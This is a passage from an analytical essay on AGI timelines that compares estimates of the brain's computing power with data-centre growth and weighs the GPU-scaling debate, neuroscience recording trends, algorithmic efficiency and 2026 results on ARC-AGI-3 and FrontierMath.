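One H100 performs about 10^15 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers and cost about $26,000 in 2025. Epoch AI compares data centres in H100-equivalents. By November 2026 it put the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million, or roughly 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

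| Estimate of the brain's speed | FLOP/s | H100-equivalents | Machines the size of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, preferred figure | 10^15 | 1 | 1/1,500,000 |
| Carlsmith, high figure from counting spikes | 10^17 | 100 | 1/15,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10^18 | 1,000 | 1/1,500 |
| Dettmers | 10^21 | 1 million | 0.7 |
| Beniaguev's network, scaled up | 2 × 10^21 | 2 million | 1.3 |
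| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolism | 10^25 | 10 billion | 6,700 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, single molecules | 10^43 | 10^28 | 7 × 10^21 |

The world's largest machine has already passed the figure that Dettmers used in 2015 to argue that the singularity was far off. He regarded that figure as a lower bound, and the machine's speed is a theoretical peak that real programs don't reach. Even so, the hardware part of his argument now looks weak. Unless the chemistry inside each cell matters, a lack of computing power no longer explains why nobody has built an AGI.

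Estimates of the hardware's cost differ widely. If Carlsmith is right, the processor for one artificial mind costs as much as a car. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) is more optimistic, giving a 75% chance that a single high-end consumer GPU from that year could run an AGI whose designers had spent a few years making it efficient. If Dettmers is right, the same mind would need most of Colossus 2, which draws about 946 megawatts, as much as 47 million human brains. AGI would then be possible but too expensive to replace most workers until the hardware became far cheaper.

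The molecular estimate of 10^43 operations a second lies above the ceiling, so continued doubling would not make it practical to reach. Even at Landauer's minimum energy, a computer that erased only one bit in each operation would need 3 × 10^22 watts, about 170,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. However, hardly anybody thinks AGI would require a machine to track single molecules.

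Running a finished mind is also the smallest of the three computing tasks. Carlsmith's middle figure for a human upbringing, 6 × 10^23 FLOP, would take Colossus 2 seven minutes at full speed. The crude estimate for evolution's search, 5 × 10^40 FLOP, would take it about a trillion years. Forty more doublings in computing speed would cut that to one year, but at two and a half years per doubling they would take a century. If engineers have to find the brain's design by brute force, hardware growth will therefore make up for their ignorance of it only very slowly.

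### Dettmers's case that growth is ending

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, an essay from December 2025, Dettmers argues that GPUs have almost stopped improving. This argument doesn't depend on his estimate for the brain.

Dettmers starts from the premise that computation is physical. A chip has to move numbers to where it combines them, and this gets harder with distance. Chips store data they will need soon in small memories called caches. The larger caches use the same technology as the smallest but are slower because their data sit further from the processor. As transistors shrink, the efficiency of arithmetic improves much faster than that of moving data. Dettmers says that engineers could easily build a chip capable of 10^19 operations per second, but nobody could supply it with numbers fast enough to use that capacity.

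The measurements support him on this. At the rates that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, ten years of progress multiply a chip's 16-bit operations by about 127 but its memory bandwidth by only about 8. Each number fetched from memory then has to be used in about 16 times as many operations as before, or the extra arithmetic units stand idle. Some programs can reuse numbers this much, but simulations of neurons are poorly suited to this because a spike triggers very little arithmetic at each synapse.

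Dettmers also claims that GPUs reached their best performance for their cost around 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have added features that each give a one-time gain, such as special circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and shorter numbers. Each step from 16-bit to 8-bit to 4-bit numbers roughly doubled the speed. But a number can't have less than one bit, and his research suggests that going below four bits gains little. He expects improvements in how chips work together in a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

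He combines this with a general rule that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. AI developers could get those resources cheaply while GPUs were improving exponentially. Now they have to pay for the growth themselves, and he expects "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling" before further scaling becomes physically infeasible.

Growth in computing performance per dollar slowed but did not stop in 2018. By Epoch AI's figures, the GB300 of 2025 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's P100 of 2016, and about 3.6 times as much as the A100 of 2020. Performance per dollar therefore rose about tenfold in the first four years and 3.6-fold in the next five, so its doubling time lengthened from about 1.2 years to 2.7. These figures are rough because the data include only one representative price for each chip.

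Dettmers could answer that the gains since 2018 all came from one-off features. That answer would make his claim difficult to refute, because almost any improvement is a one-off if described narrowly enough, including the transistor's replacement of the vacuum tube. Kurzweil predicts a sequence of improvements that each run out, so the disagreement is about whether engineers have another one ready. Dettmers has given a good reason to think they don't have one for shorter numbers, but for memory and chip design in general he relies more on his expert judgement.

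### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, answered Dettmers a week later. According to *Research POV* (2025), a summary by Together AI, where he also works, Fu accepts that the physical constraints are real but thinks today's systems are nowhere near them.

Fu's main evidence is that developers waste most of the capacity of the hardware they already have. Recent training runs, including those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often used only about 20% of their chips' theoretical speed. When people use a finished model, the share is often below 10%. Fu thinks that better software, and designing software and chips together, could provide another tenfold improvement.

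However, improving utilisation is itself a one-off gain. Going from 20% to 100% would be a fivefold gain, or 2.3 doublings, and a tenfold gain would be 3.3 doublings. These gains equal perhaps five to eight years of hardware progress at the slower rates in the table, which matters a great deal if AGI is close but very little if it needs another millionfold improvement. Perfect utilisation is also unrealistic, because moving data, the problem Dettmers raises, is one of the reasons chips stand idle.

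Fu also mentions training with 4-bit numbers. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that 4-bit training made one large run 1.9 times as fast as with 8-bit numbers, and that 4-bit versions of a finished model lost only about 1% of its accuracy on most tests. If the manufacturer's own figures hold up, some of the benefit of Dettmers's last one-off feature was still to come when he wrote.

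Fu's other argument is that models lag behind hardware. Developers trained the models of 2025 on older chips, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest ones had hardly begun to contribute. When the two men debated in January on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu added that AI agents had become good enough to help write kernels, the low-level programs that determine how efficiently a GPU runs. This is a small example of the feedback behind Kurzweil's law, since AI systems are helping to improve the software they run on.

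### What happened in 2026

Epoch AI put the largest data centre at about 470,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025. The figure for Colossus 2 in November 2026 is 1.5 million, a threefold increase in under a year. Extrapolating the trend that Pilz and colleagues had measured gives only about 920,000 by then.

Fu was right about the lag. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is the one for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If Colossus 2 ran for 100 days at 20% of its peak speed, it would perform

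1.5 × 10^21 × 0.2 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP

or five times as many operations. Companies may have done larger runs without publishing the details, but the new machines clearly leave room for bigger models than any whose size is public. Whether those models would be much more capable is a separate matter.

Dettmers's forecast is harder to judge, because his one or two years run to the end of 2027. He was probably wrong that the gains in value were already over when he wrote, since AI chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. But most of that gain came from a single generation of chips, and the series stops at the end of 2025, so we can't tell from it whether the next generation did as well. Much of the growth in 2026 also came from spending, as he said it would have to. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified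 that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

Spending can't triple every year for long. If OpenAI's did, it would reach $1.35 trillion in 2029, more than 4% of current US GDP. The company's plans already imply slower growth. It expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year from 2025 to 2027, compared with threefold a year from 2023 to 2025.

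### Power and construction

Pilz and colleagues thought electricity would be the main constraint. If their trends continue, the leading system of 2030 will contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They thought the industry could probably supply the chips and the money, but no existing industrial site uses close to that much power.

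The largest sites in 2026 use about a ninth of that 9 gigawatts. The top site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is one that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. It has 1,037 megawatts for its computers, although Colossus 2 does more computing with less power. A company that can't get 9 gigawatts in one place might train a single model across several linked sites. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks have a total of 15.7 gigawatts, which is already enough, but many companies share that power and use most of it to serve their customers.

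Gigawatt data centres take about two years to build, which makes the near future unusually easy to predict. Epoch AI expects the record to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, at Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana. The record had been doubling every seven months since August 2024, and at that rate it would reach about 6 million by then. The known plans imply a doubling time of nearly 11 months, which is still much shorter than that of Moore's law.

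Beyond that, the outlook depends partly on politics. SemiAnalysis (2026), a chip-industry research firm, considers construction for 2027 largely settled but construction for 2028 less secure, and names a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas as the biggest single risk in the United States. A freeze would delay the machines, but it would not be evidence that the technology had reached a limit.

If power and money both stop growing, better chips still provide about a third more performance each year, as they did from 2019 to 2025. If the chips stop improving too, prices could keep falling for some time as manufacturers get better at making the same design and pay off their factories. Growth is therefore more likely to fade in stages than to stop on a particular date.

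### What a fitted curve can prove

A curve fitted to past data measures how fast something grew over a period. It can also refute a claim that growth had already stopped. It can't show that growth will continue, because the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential.

The margins of error on such curves are easy to misread because they don't include the chance that the growth rate will change. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% a year for the growth of performance per dollar, but this reflects only the uncertainty in the average rate over three years of data. Within those three years, the rate went from 6% a year to about 100%. Someone who fitted the curve in mid-2024 would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped.

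Pilz and colleagues begin their curve in 2019 and acknowledge that several very large systems from 2017 and 2018 lie well above it. Starting earlier to include those systems would probably have given slower growth in the number of chips. Investment in AI also surged during the period they studied, so a long extrapolation assumes that the surge will continue.

Kurzweil avoided some of these problems by plotting a long series, the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, from the mechanical calculators of about 1900 onwards. This measure suited his purpose because it allows comparison between quite different machines and leaves out growth that comes only from spending more. A count of transistors would have begun only around 1960 and would end when some other device replaced them.

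But he also had to choose which machines to plot and what counts as a calculation, and both choices affect the slope. Modern data have the same problem. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit operations, although AI developers now mostly use shorter numbers that chips handle faster. It also counts the purchase price but not electricity or cooling, which an estimate of the cost of running an AGI for years would need to include.

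For decades chip companies used Moore's law as a timetable, planning their research and factories to keep up with it. The trend was regular partly because they chose to spend whatever it took, and such choices are a weaker basis for prediction than a law of nature.

Kurzweil claimed in a 2001 essay that the doubling time for operations per dollar was itself shrinking, from three years in the early 20th century to two in the middle and one by the time he wrote. Operations per dollar have since kept growing exponentially, as he expected, but the growth has not kept accelerating. At one doubling a year, they would have grown about 33,000-fold between 2006 and 2021, whereas the GPUs in Epoch AI's study improved about 70-fold. Counting the switch from ordinary processors to GPUs as part of the trend would narrow the difference, but the growth since 2023, at 1.7 years per doubling, is also slower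 than the rate he gave.

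## Whether knowledge grows fast enough

Allen and Greaves described the complexity brake but never measured it. Economists have since measured something close to it in other fields by estimating how much research it takes to keep progress at the same rate. Neuroscience has decades of records of how fast its instruments improve, and one test of whether its methods can explain a machine that engineers already understand.

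### How much research each step takes

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two terms:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. A doubling every two years is a continuously compounded growth rate of about 35% a year. The paper reports that the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain this rate as it had in the early 1970s, so research productivity must have fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level.

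Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier draft, objects to the word "harder". By its count, chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips about 33 million (2^25) times as dense. The next doubling would therefore add about 33 million times as many transistors to a given area as the first one did, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more people.

Both descriptions are accurate, but the useful number for the complexity brake is the increase per doubling. Spread over 25 doublings, an eighteenfold increase comes to

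18^(1/25) ≈ 1.12

so each doubling took about 12% more research than the one before. In terms of the earlier equation, dx/dt = kx/d(x), the difficulty d rose roughly as the sixth root of x. Growth becomes linear only if d rises in proportion to x, so the brake on chip design is real but weak.

Even a small slowing effect accumulates over time. With only as many researchers as in the early 1970s, the latest doubling would have taken about 36 years instead of two. Chip companies avoided this by doubling their research workforce about every 12 years. Kurzweil was right that exponential growth would continue, but better tools alone did not sustain it. It also required a growing workforce, and no industry can keep doubling its staff forever.

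Bloom and colleagues found this pattern in every industry, product and group of firms they examined, not just in chips. Nintil, a blog that discusses their work, cites a 2020 follow-up that applied the same method outside the United States. Clancy reviews this and other evidence in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* and likewise reports that technological improvements keep requiring more research. But all this evidence comes from fields where people agree on what to count, such as transistors on a chip, and nobody has a comparable unit for measuring how well we understand the brain.

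Effort in neuroscience is easier to measure than results. The Transmitter's *The State of Neuroscience* (2025) reports that the US National Institutes of Health spent $4.2 billion on neuroscience-related projects in 2008 and $10.5 billion in 2024, so spending doubled about every 12 years. In the simple model used earlier for the genome analogy, getting from 1% to 100% of a problem takes 6.64 · a · T, where T is the doubling time of total effort and a measures how steeply the difficulty rises. With T = 12, that is about 80 years if the difficulty doesn't rise (a = 1) and 160 years if a = 2. US consumer prices rose by nearly half over the same period, so in real terms T was closer to 20 years and both waits are longer.

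These estimated waits are probably too long because they don't account for improvements in tools. A dollar buys far more brain mapping now than it did in 2008. But neuroscience funding has not grown nearly as fast as Kurzweil's argument requires, so his case depends on the tools improving.

Allen and Greaves also predicted that knowledge of the brain would become more specialised as it grew. About half of the neuroscientists in The Transmitter's survey said their field was becoming more fragmented, while about a quarter said it was becoming much more interconnected. This fits the prediction only loosely, because many of those who saw fragmentation blamed the volume of research and competition between laboratories, which could also occur in a field with a simple subject.

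### How fast the instruments improve

In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording surveyed 56 studies from about five decades and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled every 7.4 years. According to Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, they expected recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years and were largely right. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, which keeps the survey up to date, still gives a doubling time of about seven years.

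Others think the pace has picked up. xcorr's *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) put the doubling time for electrodes at about 3.5 years. Stevenson then re-analysed the data and got 4.5 to 5.6 years, depending on the assumptions, which is longer than xcorr's estimate but shorter than his own from 2011.

Optical methods have improved faster than electrodes. In calcium imaging, researchers genetically alter neurons to glow when active, then film them. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the number of neurons recorded this way rose from a few thousand in 2008 to about a million in the mouse cortex by 2025. They estimate that the data rate of neural recording, which depends on both the number of neurons and how often each can be sampled, rose about a hundredfold in those 17 years. It doubled every 2.6 years, not much slower than Moore's law.

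The remaining distance is very large. Schons puts the best current recordings at a million cells, sampled about 20 times a second, or 2 × 10^7 samples per second. To follow individual spikes, he assumes 200 samples per second from every neuron. For a human brain that comes to

86 × 10^9 × 200 ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 samples per second

which is about 860,000 times the present rate, or 19.7 doublings. Schons says that data rates have grown a thousandfold over the past 40 years, but his own figures imply about twenty-thousandfold, since he starts from five cells sampled 200 times a second. The table applies each of the measured doubling times to the same gap.

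| Source of the doubling time | Doubling time | Wait for a whole human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Data rate, 2008–2025 | 2.6 years | 50 years |
| Data rate since the 1980s, from Schons's inputs | 2.8 years | 55 years |
| Electrodes, xcorr | 3.5 years | 69 years |
| Electrodes, Stevenson's re-analysis | 4.5 to 5.6 years | 89 to 110 years |
| Electrodes, Stevenson and Kording in 2011 | 7.4 years | 146 years |

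Even the fastest rate of growth leads to the 2070s, after Kurzweil's date of 2045. A mouse brain requires only about 700 times the present rate, which would take until about 2050 at 2.6 years per doubling. A TU Delft blog post extrapolated the 2011 trend to all the neurons in a human brain and got 220 years, because it started from the roughly 100 neurons that electrodes could then record.

The fastest trend probably cannot last that long. Calcium imaging gained so much because the cortex lies at the surface of the brain, where light can reach it. Most of the human brain lies too deep for that, and few people would agree to have their neurons genetically altered for imaging. Zanichelli and colleagues say that no method has yet captured individual spikes from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in species with small brains.

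### More data and more understanding

Better recordings help only if people can learn from them. Stevenson and Kording tested this by asking how well a model could predict when a neuron would fire, and whether the predictions improved as researchers recorded more neurons.

The answer depended on the model. Some models relate each neuron separately to something outside the brain, such as the direction in which an animal moves its arm. Recording more neurons doesn't improve these at all, because the model for one neuron makes no use of the others. Other models use the activity of the recorded neurons to predict one another. In data from both the motor and the visual cortex, their accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons, N:

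accuracy ≈ a + b · log₂ N

Each doubling of N therefore adds the same amount, b, to the accuracy. If N doubles every 7.4 years, accuracy grows linearly, by b every 7.4 years.

This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of the complexity brake in neuroscience. The instruments improved exponentially, but what people could predict with them improved only linearly. However, as Musacchio notes, the recordings missed nearly all of the relevant neurons. Accuracy should level off once a recording includes most of a neuron's inputs, but it could do so at a high level or a disappointing one. The result also comes from one fairly simple kind of model, and a better approach might have produced more accurate predictions from the same data.

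One such idea, which has since become central to the field, is to look for a few hidden signals that drive a whole population of neurons instead of modelling each connection. Musacchio gives a 2025 example in which Salif Komi and colleagues recorded from the spinal cord as animals walked and stopped. Three combined signals accounted for more than 80% of the variation in the neurons' firing rates. The state of the population moved around a ring during walking and settled at a point when the animal stopped.

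Kurzweil would expect results like this, since he thinks the principles of the brain are much simpler than its parts. But walking is a favourable case because it repeats the same few movements. Reading a contract or planning a holiday is far more varied, and there is no particular reason to think that three signals would describe either activity.

In *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, Kording (2011) argued that advances in molecular biology might improve experiments so much that the bottleneck would shift from obtaining data to interpreting it. A few years later, he tried to find out how good neuroscientists were at interpreting data.

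### A chip as a test animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, Atari's video game console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced every connection between its 3,510 transistors, and written a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) as the chip's behaviours, and each switch of a transistor from off to on as a neuron's spike.

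The chip was an ideal experimental subject. The researchers could record everything, at about 1.5 gigabytes per second, and could disable any part without harming the others. They also knew how the chip worked, so they could check their findings. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers to a circuit that does arithmetic, stores the result and goes on to the next instruction. Engineering students learn how each step works, down to the individual transistors.

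| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one game needed | These do simple operations, such as addition, that have nothing to do with a particular game |
| Comparing activity with the brightness of the screen | Transistors that seemed tuned to brightness | The five they show have no direct role in setting it |
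| Averaging the activity of each region | Rhythms much like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity predicts another's | Some real links between circuits | Other links that certainly exist |
| Reducing all the activity to six components | The chip's clock and its read-write signal | How it carries out an instruction |

In their most instructive experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of 1,565 others made no difference. Another 186 each mattered to only one game, and a neuroscientist who found them might have claimed to have discovered a *Donkey Kong* transistor. Neurologists have often drawn the same kind of inference from patients with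 brain injuries.

None of the methods revealed the cycle of reading, decoding and computing. Jonas and Kording conclude that unlimited data would not be enough to understand the brain, and that the methods need to improve first. This is good evidence against the view that understanding will follow more or less automatically from better recordings. It is weaker evidence for the complexity brake, the claim that the problem gets harder as people learn more, because the methods failed on a simple chip from the start.

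They acknowledge that a brain is not a processor, and that the differences could in principle make some of these methods work better on brains, although they see little reason to expect it. They also watched the chip only while it was starting up games. If they had controlled its instructions, they could have made it perform one operation repeatedly and would then have learned much more by disabling transistors. If they had known in advance that processors contain circuits for addition, they could have looked for one. This suggests that engineers might help neuroscientists by building systems from which they can learn what to look for.

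The experiment also shows the difference between understanding a system and copying it. The people who reconstructed the chip produced a perfect working copy from its wiring diagram without using any of these methods. Cannon thinks scanning will do the same for the brain. But the people who copied the chip already knew how a transistor responds to its inputs, and that information is mostly missing for neurons.

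### Progress in AI without a theory

Jonas and Kording point out that researchers have similar trouble understanding artificial neural networks, which people built and can inspect completely. They wrote in 2017 that the more complex networks were still opaque, and they took this as a bad sign for brain science, since the brain is far more complicated. The same fact is rather encouraging for AGI. If developers can keep improving systems they don't understand, slow progress in understanding the brain, or even neural networks, need not hold them back.

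Much of machine learning does advance this way. Researchers try many variations, keep those that work, and leave the explanation for later. In 2020, for example, Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, the design behind current language models, reported that a small change to one of its components improved the results. He offered no explanation and jokingly attributed the success to "divine benevolence". The field owes some ideas to brain science, such as convolutional networks, whose design goes back to studies of the visual cortex of cats in the 1950s and 1960s. But these ideas concern general organisation and do not amount to a detailed theory of cognition.

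One measure of this kind of progress is algorithmic efficiency, or how much less computation developers need to reach the same performance as before. In 2020 OpenAI calculated that matching an image-recognition network from 2012 took 44 times less computation than it had in 2012, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. For language models from 2012 to 2023, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated a halving time of about eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

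The differences within that range compound over time. Over ten years, a halving time of 14 months reduces the computation needed by a factor of about 380. At eight months the factor is about 33,000, and at five months it is nearly 17 million. A forecaster who assumes 14 months therefore expects software to contribute less than hardware, while one who assumes five months expects it to contribute far more.

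Later work has made the estimates harder to interpret. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the period's main innovations on small models. They could explain less than a hundredfold gain, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that the earlier estimate implied. Most of the rest seemed to come from replacing older networks with transformers, whose advantage increases with the amount of computation. If so, part of the apparently steady progress came from running one good idea on larger machines. Gains in algorithmic efficiency would then depend more on hardware than forecasters usually assume, and would slow down when hardware progress does.

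There may well be a brake in AI research too. Research teams and budgets have grown enormously since 2012, so a steady rate of improvement doesn't show that ideas are no harder to find. Larger models also give diminishing returns by one standard measure. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error L falls with the computation C used to train it roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

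At this rate, halving the error takes about a million (2^20) times as much computation. But a small reduction in prediction error can accompany a large gain in what a model can do, and nobody has shown that AGI requires halving the error. Efficiency figures, on the other hand, can overstate progress, because they measure how little computation developers need to repeat an earlier performance, not whether models have become more capable.

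Even so, AI software has improved much faster than our understanding of the brain has by any available measure. This is a problem for Allen and Greaves, whose argument depends on the complexity brake slowing both about equally.

### When machines do the research

Allen and Greaves assumed that people would do the research. If AI systems can do some of it, the size of the workforce no longer depends on how many scientists a country can train and pay, which removes the limit that chip companies face.

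The reply would be circular if it required AI that could do everything a researcher does, since such a system would already be an AGI. Systems that fall short of this can help only with some of the work, and the rest then sets the pace. If AI takes over a share p of the time that a project used to need, and does that part s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

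Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. It gives the following results.

| Share of the work AI takes over | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

To double the pace of research, AI therefore has to take over more than half of the work, measured by time, however fast the AI is. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve found a way to run one important part of the company's training software 23% faster. This shortened the training of the company's Gemini models by 1%, because that part accounted for only about a twentieth of the total time. An AI system had sped up the training of AI systems, which is the feedback in Kurzweil's law, but the gain was small.

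AI companies sometimes publish the share of their code that AI writes. This share can overstate how much AI speeds up a project, because writing code may be only a small part of the work, and someone still has to decide what to try, check the code and wait for the results. The companies also make these measurements themselves. People's own impressions of how much AI speeds them up can be badly wrong. In early 2025, the research group METR ran an experiment in which sixteen experienced programmers did some of their tasks with AI tools and others without. They believed the tools had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with them. AI tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' mistake is still a reason to prefer measured speed to impressions.

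The picture changes if AI ever takes over nearly all of the work. Each time its software became twice as efficient, the same chips could run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose that the next doubling of efficiency takes 12% more research than the last, as in chip design. Twice as many researchers would finish it in

1.12 / 2 = 56%

of the time. The doubling after that would take 56% as long again, and so on. If the first doubling took a year, all the later ones together would take less than 16 months. Efficiency can't really double without end, so this process would run into some limit, but a brake as weak as the one on chips would not stop it from starting.

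If each doubling of efficiency took more than twice as much research as the one before, progress would slow down even though the number of AI researchers kept doubling. So the outcome depends on whether the research needed to double the efficiency of AI software more than doubles each time. Estimates of past efficiency gains are far too uncertain to settle this, especially if many of the gains came from larger machines.

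The calculation also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much, but researchers often duplicate one another's work. More important, AI research depends on experiments, which need chips. A million AI researchers sharing one data centre would spend most of their time waiting for it. Adding chips requires more factories and power stations, and better software does little to speed up building them in the short run.

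Automated research would speed up neuroscience less than AI research. AI already traces the neurons in brain maps, although people still have to correct its mistakes, and it could presumably help to interpret recordings, a task for which Jonas and Kording found existing methods poor. But recording an hour of a mouse's behaviour takes an hour, and the mouse has to grow up first. If such steps take up half of a project's time, even a perfect AI scientist could only double its pace. Automated research would therefore be most helpful for building AGI without studying brains, the approach for which the brain's complexity matters least.

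## What systems built without copying the brain can do

AI developers train large networks on human writing and then reward them for solving problems, without waiting for neuroscientists to explain the brain. These systems are the best evidence on whether engineers can match human abilities without copying a brain.

Most of this evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. In 2026 scores rose so fast that several benchmarks stopped being useful, and critics doubt that these benchmarks ever measured intelligence.

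### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 simple video games. Each is played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but is not told the rules or the goal. The player has to work out both by experimenting, and plan a way to win. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. The 25 public games have 183 levels, according to *Schema* (2026), a study of AI agents that explore unknown environments.

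The foundation's paper on the test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes several precautions against shortcuts. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge is little help. The designers considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions. They also rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. The other 110 games are private, and their rules overlap little with the public games' rules. Official scores for commercial models come from 55 of the private games.

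The score for a level depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful human player needs h actions and the AI system needs a, the system gets

(h/a)²

up to a cap slightly above the human level. A system that takes twice as many actions as a person therefore gets 25%. The foundation stops a run after about five times the human number, so even the clumsiest completed level earns about 4%. The best model in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% overall. A score that low means it failed nearly every level, not just that it was slow.

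The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it without having seen it before. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, so a perfect score is well above what an ordinary person achieves.

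Scores then rose very quickly. The figures below come mainly from the ARC Prize foundation's own table, *Results*, and from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the foundation announced in December. The two columns show scores for different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what the model can see and remember.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
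|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The foundation's table doesn't identify the harness used for Fable 5.2's 97.7% result, but it was presumably the adapter, since Faisal reports 81.2% with the standard harness.

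### Why one model has two scores

OpenAI found the main cause of the gap in July. Its engineers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company credits with solving old problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. They discovered that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving it with only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the model lost its oldest moves too. When the engineers let it keep its reasoning and summarise old material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

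ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two setups, described in its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter preserved its hidden reasoning and summarised long conversations, as OpenAI's own products do. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points higher than its best score on the Standard harness.

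Nobody designed the adapter for these games, which is a reason to doubt that it does the thinking for the model. Some harnesses, by contrast, contain a lot of human ingenuity. One that researchers designed by hand raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in a game the researchers hadn't seen, the model scored 0% with or without it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet made roughly the same distinction, ruling out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but accepting general settings available to every customer.

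The standard score is right for comparing companies or following progress over time, and a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months is already very steep. The score with the adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because people don't forget their plans after every move.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that machines able to finish the games would still be less efficient than people. Its staff instead found that once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

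They also found that Astra did this by inventing a compact, algebra-like notation for each game, which recorded where objects were and which moves to make next. In a separate experiment, Astra could write and run code as it played. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. Fjelland argued that computers can't deal with causes because they can't intervene in the world, but Astra can intervene, at least inside a game.

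Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. The human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they completed, so Astra cost nearly 20 times as much as a successful person. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI allows up to five times the human cost.

### Research mathematics and longer tasks

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 tests a very different ability: solving research-level mathematics problems that could take a specialist weeks and have answers a computer can check. When Epoch AI introduced it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. It then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

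The two scores aren't quite comparable, because Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and in June published a corrected set, with 43 problems in Tier 4. But even if the faulty problems were impossible to solve, an error rate of 42% would explain less than half of the rise.

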